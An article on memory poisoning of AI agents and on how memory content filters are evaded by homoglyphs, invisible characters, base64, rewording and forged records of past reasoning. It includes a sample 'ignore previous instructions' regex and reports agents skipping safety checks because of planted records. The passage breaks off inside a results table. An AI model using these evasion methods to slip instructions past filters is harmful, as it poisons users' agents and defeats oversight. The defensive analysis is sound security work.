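# Can content filters on AI agent memory be evaded by encoding, rewording or splitting instructions?

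## What does a content filter on an agent's memory check?

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. The model itself retains nothing between conversations, which is why many agents keep notes on things like the user's preferences, the layout of a project or how an earlier task turned out. Agent memory is the text that an agent stores in one session and reads back in later ones, and each stored item is an entry. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful content into that memory so that it affects later sessions. To defend against this, some systems run each entry through a content filter, which is any check that judges an entry by its text alone.

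OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, calls the problem "Memory & Context Poisoning". It is category ASI06 in OWASP's 2026 list for AI agents, which FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* sets out. According to the *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, the category covers notes as well as the document collections that models search for reference and the context window, which is the text a model works from at a given moment. OWASP also has a project for filtering memory, Agent Memory Guard.

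### From a web page to the model's context

IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* and TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* both describe a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint that follows an attack from a web page to an agent's recommendation. A travel assistant uses a browser tool to look for advice on disruption. The tool downloads a page containing a line, invisible to human visitors, that names one company as the official provider for emergency bookings. Because language models handle raw web code badly, a separate program extracts the text as plain prose, hidden and visible alike. The model treats the line as a useful fact about how the organisation arranges travel and stores it. A month later, an airline cancels the user's flight, and the agent retrieves the entry and recommends the attacker's company.

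The write path consists of arrival, extraction and storage. In the remaining steps, called the read path, the system retrieves an entry and places it in the model's context.

Besides web pages, text can enter an agent's memory from the user's messages, tool output, and other agents that write to the same store. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a memory system called Aegis that assigns each entry a trust level based on its channel. User messages and system configuration count as internal or privileged, while tool output, web content and writes from other agents count as untrusted. The record of an entry's channel is called its provenance. Provenance doesn't establish whether an entry is true, because any channel can carry accurate or false text. A content filter in the strict sense ignores provenance and checks only the words.

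The words a content filter can check depend on how the memory entry was created. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system as a triple (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is a function from the current context to an update of the store, and R is a function from a query to a subset of the entries. The paper finds four situations in which W runs. The agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something. It may follow a standing rule in its system prompt (the operator's permanent instructions), such as to save whatever seems important. It may compress a long conversation into notes when the context window fills up or the session ends. Or it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

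After an explicit instruction, the agent stores exactly what the text dictated, so a filter on memory writes checks the attacker's own words. In the other three cases, the model chooses what to store and how to phrase it, so the filter checks the model's summary, which may omit the wording that would have revealed the attack.

An ordinary prompt injection is text in the input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. It works only while it is in the context, so the attacker has to deliver it again each time. A poisoned memory entry needs only one successful write, as Dash and colleagues point out, and after that the agent's own software retrieves it. The entry also has better standing than the web page did, because the agent read the page as outside material but the model receives the entry as part of its own notes. Dash and colleagues find no robust mechanism in current systems for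 tracking where such notes came from.

The effect can also be delayed. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher compares the agent to an employee with a notebook in which someone has slipped a false line about an approval. The line has no effect until a relevant request comes up. Some of the 2,614 simulated attack sequences in that research looked like normal behaviour through much of the interaction, and evaluations that examined single steps could miss them.

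Researchers at Cisco found a case of such persistence in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to the co-lead of the ASI06 category in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a developer only had to copy a software repository, let the agent help, and approve the packages it proposed to install. Harmful content then reached the agent's persistent memory and its global hooks, scripts that run automatically at set points. It also influenced a highly trusted layer of instructions through the system prompt. The content persisted across projects and reboots. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt.

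### How Hermes Agent stores, loads and scans its entries

Hermes Agent, an open agent from Nous Research, loads its memory into the system prompt by design. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, it keeps two files. One holds up to 2,200 characters (8 to 15 typical entries) of notes on the agent's environment and lessons learned. The other holds a user profile of up to 1,375 characters (5 to 10 entries). The software copies both files in full into the system prompt at the start of each session, and the copy stays fixed until the session ends. A new entry is saved to disk immediately but reaches the model only in the next session. On a messaging platform, where one session can run for weeks, a new entry may take a long time to have any effect.

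The agent adds, changes and removes entries through a memory tool. By default it saves entries without approval, though users can switch on an approval step. A background review after a turn may also save entries. The tool scans each entry before accepting it and blocks text that matches patterns for prompt injection, credential theft or back doors through SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to a remote machine. It also blocks any entry with invisible Unicode characters, which are encoded in the text but don't show on the screen. GitLab's *CVE-2026-10223* (2026) records an injection weakness in this scanner.

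Hermes also retains things outside the two files. It can turn completed tasks into skills, which are procedures it loads when a matching task comes up. Dash and colleagues report that skill files were saved to disk with no inspection of their content. They rate skills as a higher-impact target than notes, because a skill directs what the agent does instead of only informing it.

Larger memories don't fit in the prompt, so a vector store selects which entries to include. It converts each entry and the incoming question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the entries whose numbers are closest to the question's. In Karunanidhi's tests, the store held roughly 250 exchanges for each question and returned 15. An attacker's entry must therefore pass the filter and also resemble what a user will later ask. The resemblance was easy to achieve. For each of 120 questions,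 Karunanidhi planted three false exchanges that reused the question's key words, and one of the three ranked first every time. False entries made up 20% of what the store returned, or three in 15, the same number planted for each question.

Hermes puts every entry that the scanner accepts into the model's context in every later session, whether or not it is relevant, so security depends more on scanning entries before they are saved. Both files are small enough for a person to read in a few minutes, which helps the defender.

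### Four kinds of check

The scan in Hermes is a pattern scanner, a filter that looks for listed keywords or regular expressions. A regular expression is a compact description of a set of strings. A textbook rule against prompt injection might read:

```
ignore\s+(all\s+)?previous\s+instructions
```

The part `\s+` matches one or more spaces, tabs or line breaks, and the question mark makes the bracketed word "all" optional. The software tries the rule at each position in the text in turn. In "Please ignore all previous instructions", the rule first matches at the eighth character, where "ignore" begins, and the scanner reports a match. In "Builds fail if you ignore the previous migration", the rule matches "ignore" and the space after it, then fails because the next word is "the" rather than "all" or "previous". A security engineer's note that "the phrase ignore previous instructions is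 in our test suite" is harmless but still triggers a match, because the rule compares characters and doesn't take the sentence's purpose into account.

Memory filters can also check for secrets. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026) describes a hook in the company's NemoClaw software that intercepts writes to memory files and checks them for 14 patterns typical of passwords and access keys. Such a hook keeps secrets out of memory but does not defend against planted instructions, so "memory scanning" in a product description may refer to either kind of check.

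A pattern scanner compares characters, so it helps to convert the text to one standard form first. This normalisation can include converting capitals to lower case, decoding encoded passages and replacing look-alike characters with ordinary ones. Another part of Hermes, the rules that stop dangerous shell commands, provides an example. Nous Research's *Security* explains that these rules run over normalised variants of the command, so that simple tricks with quotation marks do not defeat them. The page also warns that this normalisation cannot resolve every variable, alias or renamed program, and refers operators who need real containment to operating-system permissions.

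A model-based classifier replaces the list of patterns with a trained model. Some are small models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of attacks and harmless text so that they can score new passages. Karunanidhi tested two well-known ones, ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector and Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2. The operator sets a threshold for the score, and a lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless notes. Other classifiers use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to say whether a text is an attack. An LLM judge needs no special training, but each check usually requires a network call, and the judge itself must read the suspicious text.

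Designers often combine these checks. Aegis, which Karunanidhi's own company develops, passes each entry through up to four stages. The first checks length, structure and encoding, the second looks for personal data and keys, and the third applies fixed patterns for injection. The fourth, an optional LLM judge, runs only when the entry comes from an untrusted or unknown channel, when other agents will be able to read it, or when the fixed patterns have flagged but not blocked it. An entry's source can therefore affect how many checks it gets, but each verdict is based on the text.

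A filter can check content at three points. It can scan outside text before the model reads it, and Nous Research lists such a scan for project files among the security layers of Hermes. It can check a finished entry when the agent writes it to memory. It can also check whatever is about to enter the context when the agent reads from memory. This last check can compare several entries and apply rules that did not exist when the agent stored them, but it has to run again at every retrieval.

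When the filter finds something suspicious in an entry, the system can allow the entry, perhaps with a warning label, redact the suspicious passage and store the rest, quarantine the entry out of the agent's reach until someone decides, or block it. Hermes blocks it. Aegis rejects an entry when the judge's confidence reaches 0.8 and adds a flag when the confidence is lower but still above a set threshold. According to IT Pro, Forcepoint proposes giving each entry a risk score and responding to high scores by rejecting the entry, quarantining it, asking the user or marking it "untrusted". TechRadar reports that the score also depends on where the entry came from, whether a user confirmed it and whether it contradicts an older entry, which goes beyond a content filter as defined here.

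### The attacker, in theory and in practice

In the usual threat model, the attacker can get content written to memory through an untrusted channel, by publishing a page that the agent will read or by influencing a tool's output, but cannot edit the store directly. Dash and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot read the memory, change the system prompt, pose as the user or observe the agent's reasoning, and does not know which model is in use. Karunanidhi's attacker may also know what questions the agent is likely to get, which seems a reasonable assumption for an assistant with a public purpose. A filter on the write path does not stop an intruder who can already edit the memory files on disk.

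In the best-documented real cases, the instruction arrives as if the user had typed it. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of links from email traffic, Microsoft counted 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, all real businesses promoting themselves. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time. Dash and colleagues exclude instructions that arrive this way from their threat model, and a provenance record based on channels would presumably label them as the user's own messages.

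These prompts were also crude. All of them contained phrases such as "remember" or "in future conversations", which Microsoft advises security teams to search for in links. Applying the same rule to the memory itself would wrongly flag legitimate requests, because users say "remember" when they want the agent to save something. The Hermes documentation gives a request worded this way as an example of what the agent should save.

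Microsoft's cases involved no hackers or scammers, and security researchers produced the travel assistant and Claude Code cases. O'Flaherty's November article, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (2026), also presents memory poisoning as a danger that researchers are warning about. TechRadar reports demonstrations against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot, but adds that the high success rates in one well-known academic attack came from idealised conditions. The figures from Karunanidhi and from Dash and colleagues also come from tests using attacks that researchers wrote, many of which were harder to spot than the prompts companies have actually sent.

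### Recall, false positives and attack success

Three rates describe how a filter performs. Recall is the share of harmful entries that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate entries that it flags. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. The counts in this table are invented.

| | Harmful entries | Legitimate entries |
|---|---|---|
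| Reach the filter | 100 | 1,900 |
| Filter flags and blocks | 80 | 38 |
| Agent stores | 20 | 1,862 |
| Agent later acts on, as the attacker wished | 9 | – |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is 38 out of 1,900, or 2%. The attack success rate is 9 out of 100, or 9%, if success means that the agent acted on the entry. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if the store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it afterwards, whether or not the agent acts on it. By that definition, the attack success rate in the same table is 20%. Their own average across Hermes and another agent, OpenClaw, was 50.46%, which is not comparable with a rate from a study that counts harmful actions.

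Harmful entries are rare in ordinary use, so even with a false positive rate of 2%, most of a filter's alarms can be mistakes. Suppose that 10 entries in 10,000 are harmful. The filter from the table would catch 8 of them and also flag about 200 legitimate ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be mistakes. Stacking filters adds more false positives. Aegis counts an entry as flagged if any stage flags it. Under that rule, two stages with false positive rates of 2% and 3% that err independently would together flag about 4.9% of legitimate entries. Recall also rises, but by less if both stages miss the same attacks.

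Testers measure recall on a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 20% chance of getting past the filter and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 67% after five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% after ten. This matters more for memory than for a single conversation, because an entry that gets through once stays there. An adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after learning how the defence responds, should succeed more often than these figures suggest.

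Karunanidhi separately objects to the attack success rate because it can be the same for a memory that resisted an attack and one that the attack filled with useless material. The rate also doesn't measure how much the defence impairs the agent when nobody is attacking. Karunanidhi therefore measures how many ordinary questions the agent still answers correctly while its memory contains the false entries.

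An attacker can lower a filter's recall in three broad ways. Encoding changes the characters but keeps the meaning recoverable, for instance by using invisible characters or homoglyphs, which look like ordinary letters but have different codes. Rewording keeps ordinary characters but phrases the instruction in a way the filter does not classify as an attack. Fragmentation splits one instruction across several entries, each harmless when read alone.

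## Can encoded or disguised characters get an instruction past the filter?

Unicode, the standard that almost all software uses for text, gives each character a number called a code point. The Latin letter c is U+0063 and the Cyrillic letter с is U+0441, but the two look identical in most fonts. A pattern scanner compares the code points in an entry with those in its rules, so a single Cyrillic letter can stop a word from matching a rule written in Latin letters. Language models are trained on a lot of misspelt, foreign and encoded text, and they can often still recognise the intended word.

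The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* lists failure to scan memory writes for encoded instructions and homoglyphs (look-alike characters) as a common mistake, because keyword filters miss such text while models still interpret it.

To get past the filter this way, an instruction must stay disguised until the agent stores it. If the model first summarizes the text in its own words, the summary will probably use ordinary letters, which removes the disguise before the scanner checks the entry. The model must also be able to decipher the instruction when it later retrieves the entry. A test that only counts what a filter misses doesn't measure whether the model can do this, so it can overstate the danger of heavily altered text.

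### One word in four forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) uses "scope" as an example because all five of its letters have Cyrillic lookalikes. The table gives the word's code points in four forms, before and after NFKC, a standard type of normalisation.

| Form of "scope" | Code points before | Code points after NFKC | Step that restores the ordinary word |
|---|---|---|---|
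| Ordinary Latin | U+0073 U+0063 U+006F U+0070 U+0065 | Unchanged | None needed |
| Full-width | U+FF53 U+FF43 U+FF4F U+FF50 U+FF45 | U+0073 U+0063 U+006F U+0070 U+0065 | NFKC |
| Cyrillic look-alikes | U+0455 U+0441 U+043E U+0440 U+0435 | Unchanged | Look-alike mapping |
| Latin with a zero-width space | U+0073 U+200B U+0063 U+006F U+0070 U+0065 | Unchanged | Removal of invisible characters |

The zero-width space in the last row is one of many invisible characters. Others control how neighbouring letters join, or whether text runs left to right or right to left.

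Two further classes are altered spacing and reversible encoding. Altered spacing keeps the letters but puts gaps inside a word or uses unusual space characters between words. A reversible encoding rewrites the whole text in another system. Base64, for instance, represents any data with 64 common characters and turns "scope" into `c2NvcGU=`.

A person reading a memory file would notice full-width letters or a block of base64. Most readers would miss zero-width spaces and Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so manual review of a small memory like Hermes's needs a display that marks these characters.

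### The Agent Memory Guard benchmark

Agent Memory Guard, OWASP's filter for agent memory, runs a series of detectors whenever an agent reads from or writes to its memory. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that, in the project's own benchmark, the filter flagged 37 of 40 attacks, a recall of 92.5%. It flagged none of the 15 benign samples, but that is too few samples to show that false positives are rare.

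It caught all the prompt injections and all the attempts to change protected keys, which are named items that the agent may not alter. It also caught 83% of the leaks of sensitive data and 80% of the oversized entries. It missed three cases in total, two of them leaks, so the percentages imply 12 leaks and five oversized entries. The other two categories share the remaining 23 cases, so the perfect score on prompt injection comes from fewer than 23 texts.

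None of the three misses involved a disguise. Two were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern scanner's rules allowed. One had 37 characters after its prefix instead of 36, and the extra character was enough to prevent a match. The developers fixed the lengths because looser rules would flag more of the random strings in technical text. The third miss was a 58,913-byte block of nested data, just under the 64 KB limit. In production, a separate check for sudden growth would catch it, but the benchmark starts every test with no history to compare against.

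Vaishnavi Gudur, who created and leads the project, described the current rules to Help Net Security as a first layer. The code is open, so anyone can read them. Detectors for sensitive data are vulnerable because base64, split-up characters or homoglyphs can evade a detector that doesn't normalise text before matching. The same reasoning applies to any rule that looks for the wording of an injection. It doesn't apply to protected keys, because the software checks the item's name rather than its text, or to values that must never change, because the software compares their cryptographic fingerprints.

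Gudur also announced a set of test payloads designed with knowledge of the published rules. They are to become part of AgentThreatBench, a benchmark in the public collection inspect_evals. OWASP's description of version 0.2.2 mentions no normalisation step. A later announcement, also titled *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, claims that version 0.3.0 detects 94.2% of attacks on AgentThreatBench with machine learning switched on, but this overall figure doesn't show how well the software handles encoded text.

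Promotional posts about the project report larger tests. One says that all 25 encoded payloads were detected. But it claims more than 200 payloads in total, while its categories add up to 152, and its overall recall is 92.5%, the same figure as in the 40-attack test. Such figures are a poor basis for estimating recall on disguised text.

### Removing, folding and mapping characters

A scanner can undo most character changes before it applies its rules, starting by removing invisible characters. *enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes a hardened version of the OpenClaw agent that cleans outside text before the model receives it. The software replaces control characters with a visible placeholder and deletes five zero-width characters and those that override text direction. The listed steps do not include NFKC or a look-alike table, so the full-width and Cyrillic forms of "scope" would pass through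 unchanged.

Metere's last step inserts a zero-width character before code-block markers, which stops untrusted text from closing a quoted block early. A later filter that blocks every invisible character would therefore flag some text that this software had just cleaned. Developers who combine such tools need to agree on which invisible characters are legitimate. They can avoid maintaining their own list of invisible characters, because Unicode already assigns the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point to characters that software normally does not display.

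The next step is NFKC, or Normalization Form KC, where K stands for compatibility and C for composition. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), the software uses a table to break each character down, puts any accents into a fixed order and then recombines letters and accents. The table links versions of the same abstract character. For example, it gives ordinary s as the equivalent of full-width s, a Latin s that takes up as much room as a Chinese character. UnicodeFYI's *NFKC (Compatibility Composition)* notes that full-width letters are common in Chinese, Japanese and Korean input, so their presence alone is weak evidence of an attack.

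Cyrillic с looks like Latin c but is a different letter. NFKC leaves it unchanged because it normalizes characters by identity rather than appearance. If it merged the two, Russian words would come out in a mixture of alphabets.

Look-alikes therefore need a separate table, which the Unicode Consortium publishes as its confusables data. The standard that accompanies the data, UTS #39, defines a "skeleton" for each string. For text that runs from left to right, the software computes it in four steps:

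1. Break accented characters into letters and accents.
2. Remove the characters with the ignorable property.
3. Replace each remaining character with the representative of its look-alike group.
4. Put the accents into standard order again.

Two strings count as confusable if their skeletons are equal. The Latin and Cyrillic forms of "scope" have the same skeleton, so a scanner that compares skeletons would match both.

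The scanner also has to convert its own patterns. The digit 1, for example, becomes a lower-case l in a skeleton, so a rule that contains "1" would never match unless it went through the same mapping. The order of NFKC normalization and confusables mapping also matters, because they convert some characters differently. The developer paultendo compared the two in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* and found 31 such characters. For example, NFKC turns the long s of old printing into s, while the confusables data group it with f.

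The look-alike table has about 6,565 entries, by paultendo's count, but it is incomplete. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo scanned 23,317 characters in 230 fonts and found 793 Latin look-alikes missing from the table. The table also contains errors, according to a library author in paultendo's *confusable detection without nfkc*, who calls the default list "extremely buggy" and reports needing manual exceptions for basic Latin and Greek characters.

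A simpler check flags words that mix alphabets, such as a Latin word with one Cyrillic letter. It works without a look-alike table and catches characters missing from the table, provided they belong to another alphabet. It fails when every letter comes from the same foreign alphabet, as when "scope" is written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium warns that flagging every word that could be mistaken for one in another alphabet would flag a large number of legitimate Latin and Cyrillic strings. A memory filter should therefore use the look-alike table only to search for its listed phrases, so that an ordinary Russian note is not flagged unless it resembles one of them.

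NFKC replaces no-break spaces with ordinary ones but doesn't remove spaces inside words. To catch these, the scanner can also check a copy of the text with all spaces removed. Short rules can produce false matches on that copy, because "no table" becomes "notable", but a long phrase is unlikely to appear by accident.

### How far homoglyphs reduce detection

The clearest recent measurements come from a different task, distinguishing AI-written text from human writing. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) tested a classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model that developers often fine-tune for classification. They replaced a share of the characters in AI-written English texts with homoglyphs and counted how many texts the classifier then classified as human-written.

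| Share of characters replaced | Average number of replacements per text | Texts that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 15 | 13% |
| 10% | 30 | 32% |
| 15% | 45 | 40% |
| 20% | 60 | 41% |
| 30% | 89 | 41% |

Creanga and Dinu attribute the effect to how such a model processes text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A homoglyph turns a common token into rare or unknown ones, for which the model's learned statistics help little.

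They then tried two of the remedies on the texts with 20% replacement. NFKC had no effect, and 41% still evaded detection. A look-alike mapping reduced that to 2%. This is what one would expect from the Unicode tables, and it shows that a model-based classifier needs this preparation too. The evasion rate may be higher than 2% with an adaptive attacker, who could search for characters outside the researchers' table of common look-alikes.

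The evasion rates themselves don't apply to memory filters. Creanga and Dinu tested one detector, on English text only, and at its default setting it labelled 76.3% of human-written research abstracts as AI-written. A detector that flags text less readily would presumably be easier to evade.

The effect should be much larger for a pattern scanner, because any change within a listed phrase breaks the match. The phrase "ignore previous instructions" has 26 letters. If each letter has a 5% chance of being replaced, the chance that all 26 stay intact is 0.95²⁶, or about 26%. A rule that looks for the exact phrase without normalising the text first would therefore miss it about 74% of the time. If each letter had a 20% chance of being replaced, the rule would miss the phrase more than 99% of the time.

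Filters for prompt injection show a similar weakness. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six filters, including commercial ones. The filters often missed attacks with altered characters, though some missed far more than others. These results are relevant to memory because Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers construct injections, class memory poisoning as a new channel for familiar techniques.

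### Decoding the text and choosing what to store

None of these steps affects base64, because it uses only basic Latin letters, digits and a few symbols, which every form of Unicode normalisation leaves unchanged. The scanner has to find stretches of text that could be encoded, decode them and check whether the result is readable. If it is, the scanner has to repeat the whole sequence on the decoded text, which may contain homoglyphs or another layer of encoding. Limits on the number of rounds and the output size keep a deeply nested entry from tying up the scanner. Entries that reach a limit can be quarantined.

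A programming agent's notes can contain many strings that look encoded but aren't, such as software version identifiers, file checksums and test data. A filter that blocked every long string of letters and digits would also block these notes. Git's 40-character version identifiers, for example, use only characters that also appear in base64. Decoding one as base64 produces meaningless bytes, so the readability check separates most such strings from hidden sentences.

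A scanner can decode only the formats it has decoders for. There is no complete list of reversible encodings, and a capable model may be able to decode one that the scanner can't. AWS recommends measures that don't depend on recognising the format. A schema can fix the type, maximum length and permitted values of each field, so a field for the user's preferred language cannot hold a long encoded passage. Ambiguous entries go to a queue for human review, together with the agent, session, time and source.

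AWS also advises developers to check every write path, including tool output, messages from other agents and the merging of older entries. The Unicode Consortium points out that when software joins two normalised strings, the result may not be normalised, because accents can rearrange where the strings meet. The larger risk is that merging produces new text that no filter has checked, so AWS places a second check before this step.

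Ideally the system stores the text that the scanner checked. If the scanner cleans a temporary copy and the system stores the original, the model later receives characters that the scanner never checked in that form. Storing the cleaned version avoids this, but it isn't always possible, for example when the cleaned version is a skeleton. The Unicode Consortium says that skeletons are not meant for display and likens them to hashcodes, which are used only for comparison. Skeletons can also change between versions of Unicode. An agent that stored them would fill its memory with altered digits and garbled foreign words.

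NFKC has milder side effects, but it changes the meaning of some notes. It turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so "10² requests" becomes "102 requests". The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

A workable compromise is to store a lightly cleaned text, with unneeded invisible characters removed and full-width letters converted, and to run the rules over several versions of it, including the stored text, its NFKC form, its skeleton, a copy without spaces and any decoded passages. If a rule matches any version, the system blocks or quarantines the entry. Hermes already checks shell commands in a similar way. Pattern matching is fast enough for this, at least with small memories. Agent Memory Guard's median time per check was 59 microseconds, according to Help Net Security, so several passes would hardly delay an agent that waits seconds for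 a model's reply.

### Which gaps a filter can close

Invisible characters are the easiest gap to close in English text, where they have almost no legitimate use, but other languages need some of them. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner between two of its characters and "names of" without it. The Sinhala name of Sri Lanka needs an invisible joiner to display correctly. Many emoji use the same joiner to combine separate pictures into one, such as a family. A filter that strips all joiners corrupts such text. If a filter instead blocks every entry that contains an invisible character, as Hermes does, Persian speakers may find that the agent rejects ordinary sentences.

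A filter can avoid most of this damage by allowing joiners only where the script requires them. The Unicode Consortium provides rules for this, such as permitting the non-joiner where it breaks the connection between two cursive letters. It wrote them for identifiers such as user names and domain names, so developers have to add their own rule for emoji. With those exceptions in place, a filter can always remove an invisible character from the middle of an English word. It can handle full-width letters and unusual spaces just as easily, because Unicode defines their ordinary equivalents.

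A lookup table can't catch every homoglyph. The 793 characters that paultendo found can go into a supplementary table, but new fonts and new versions of Unicode will produce others, and resemblance is a matter of degree. A check for mixed alphabets catches some of the homoglyphs that the table misses. The drop from 41% to 2% in Creanga and Dinu's test suggests that few common substitutions get through, though nobody has shown this for agent memory.

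A scanner cannot catch every encoded instruction by decoding alone, because it would need a decoder for every scheme that a model can undo. An agent that stores only short notes on a user's preferences could refuse all text that isn't recognisable language without losing much. A programming agent has good reasons to store strings that the scanner cannot interpret, so its operator must either accept some of them or send them to a person for review.

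## Can rewording get an instruction past the filter?

After a scanner has removed any disguise from the text, it must still recognise what the words mean. A reworded instruction uses only ordinary letters, so normalisation doesn't change it, and the model can interpret the new wording about as well as the old.

A pattern scanner can catch a little rewording because a regular expression can list alternatives at each position. One rule with ten synonyms in each of four positions contains 40 words and matches 10,000 sentences. But those sentences all have the same structure, and an attacker can also phrase the request as a question, a condition, a description of good practice or a remark about what the user would like. Each of these needs its own rules. Every added synonym also has ordinary uses, so a longer list catches more attacks but flags more harmless notes.

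### The flaw in Hermes Agent's scanner

The weakness GitLab lists as CVE-2026-10223 took very little rewording to exploit. Eric-j (2026) reported in *NousResearch hermes-agent &lt;= v2026.4.30 Injection (CWE-74)* that a pattern in Hermes's memory scanner allowed only one word between two keywords.

Nous Research has fixed the flaw. GitLab lists version 0.15.0, released on 28 May 2026, as the fixed version and all earlier versions as affected. Eric-j had reported the flaw to VulDB, a vulnerability database, on 7 May. VulDB accepted the report on 31 May, and the CVE record appeared on 1 June, four days after the fix. According to that record, which Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, reproduces in *CVE-2026-10223 (GCVE-0-2026-10223)* (2026), an exploit was public and Nous Research had not responded to the report. GitLab rates the flaw's severity at 6.3 out of 10. The US cybersecurity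 agency CISA judged that attackers could not automate the exploit and that its impact was partial.

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent v0.15.0 (2026.5.28)* (2026) announces a shared pattern file with about 15 new patterns, and a scan of stored memory when the agent loads it. An entry that passed the old scanner should therefore be checked against the new patterns the next time the agent loads its memory. Before this version, different parts of Hermes used different lists. Miggo's *CVE 2026 9366*, on a related flaw, describes separate and inadequate lists for project files and memory files. The scanner for skills also had trouble with multi-word prompts, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-9353* (2026) records as a separate flaw. With one shared list, the developers need to correct such a mistake only once.

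The patterns now allow a limited number of extra words between keywords, according to the developers' comments in *threat patterns*, a copy of the shared file. Without a limit, the scanner could spend a long time trying every possible gap in a long text. A wide gap also produces false matches. A rule that looks for "ignore" and "instructions" with up to six words between them would match "Ignore the typos in the old setup instructions", which a programming agent might reasonably note down. The wider rule still fails if the attacker replaces either keyword.

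According to the same comments, the developers left out expressions such as "you must" because they are too common in legitimate instructions to indicate an attack. The new patterns look instead for clearly hostile behaviour or for vocabulary typical of software that controls infected machines remotely. Hermes searches tool results more broadly than memory entries, but it blocks text only where the user can step in, for instance when the agent saves an entry or installs a skill. These choices reduce false positives, but they also mean that an instruction in ordinary, polite English may not match any pattern.

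### From commands to preferences

A reworded command still addresses the agent and tells it to do something, often something unrelated to its current task. A model-based classifier can learn to recognise this without a list of phrases, so this kind of rewording is a much bigger problem for pattern scanners than for model-based classifiers.

Some parts of an instruction are also hard to reword. If the attacker wants the agent to send data somewhere, recommend a company or install a program, the entry usually has to name the address, company or program. In Forcepoint's travel demonstration, for example, the poisoned entry had to name the attacker's company to be of any use to the attacker. A filter can look for such names and addresses regardless of the wording around them. It could hold back any entry that contains a web domain the user has never approved, though it would also hold back a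 note about a useful new website.

The attacker can go further and turn the command into a user preference or an organisation's policy, which are the kinds of things agent memory is meant to store. According to the Hermes documentation, the agent saves preferences, corrections and project conventions without being asked. Nous Research gives this example of a good entry: "Don't use sudo for Docker commands, user is in docker group". (`sudo` runs a program with administrator rights.) This is a legitimate instruction not to do something, and it concerns security settings. A harmful entry can have the same grammar and subject.

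A filter can still assess how much damage the agent would do by following an entry. A preference for tabs over spaces is harmless whoever wrote it, but one about whom to pay, which sources to trust or when to ask for confirmation could be harmful if it came from an attacker. A filter can sort entries by subject and send the potentially harmful ones to the user for approval. It would stop some genuine preferences, but users would have to approve far fewer entries than under Hermes's optional approval step, which applies to everything the agent saves.

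Hermes 0.15.0 also labels recalled memory as informational instead of authoritative. This could help against an explicit command, because the model has been told that its notes are not orders. It probably helps less against an instruction worded as a user preference, since the agent is supposed to act on the user's preferences.

### Summaries that reword the text

Sometimes the agent does the rewording itself, by recording an instruction from a web page as a fact or a preference when it summarizes the session. This can happen even if the attacker didn't plan it. Summaries describe what happened and what people want, so they can easily turn an order into a statement.

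This could happen at several points in Hermes. When its memory is full, the agent has to shorten or remove entries before it can add another, and Nous Research advises merging related entries once the memory is more than 80% full. If the user assigns the background review to a different model from the main one, that model receives recent messages word for word but only a summary of older ones. An instruction in an older message may therefore be rewritten twice before the memory scanner checks it.

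A summary may also omit the harmful part, which protects the agent. Neither outcome is certain, so both the page and the finished entry need to be scanned. The page contains the attacker's wording, which is more likely to look like a command, and the entry contains what the model will read in later sessions. If the page scan lets suspicious text through with a warning, the system should attach that warning to any entry the agent writes from the page.

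Louck (2026), whose argument Karunanidhi discusses, points out that when an agent summarizes text from an untrusted source, the summary can look like the agent's own work. A filter that treats the agent's own notes more leniently would then be just as lenient with an attacker's text.

### Forged records of past reasoning

An entry can influence the agent without containing a request or preference. Some agents store records of earlier decisions and checks so they do not have to repeat them. If an attacker plants a record of a safety check that never took place, the agent may conclude that it can skip the check.

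In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested this on three simulated agents. One imported medical records, one answered questions with a search tool and one shopped online. They planted forged records, then added more entries that cited the earlier ones as precedent. They counted an attack as successful if the agent acted safely with an empty memory but did what the attacker wanted with the poisoned one.

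They assumed an attacker who could write to the store and label entries as the agent's own. The publisher of a web page wouldn't have that access, but a compromised plugin might. In MINJA, an earlier attack they cite, the attacker got an agent to store harmful records using only ordinary queries.

The table gives attack success rates, from 50 trials per setting.

| Agent | Model | No defence | Keyword filter | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
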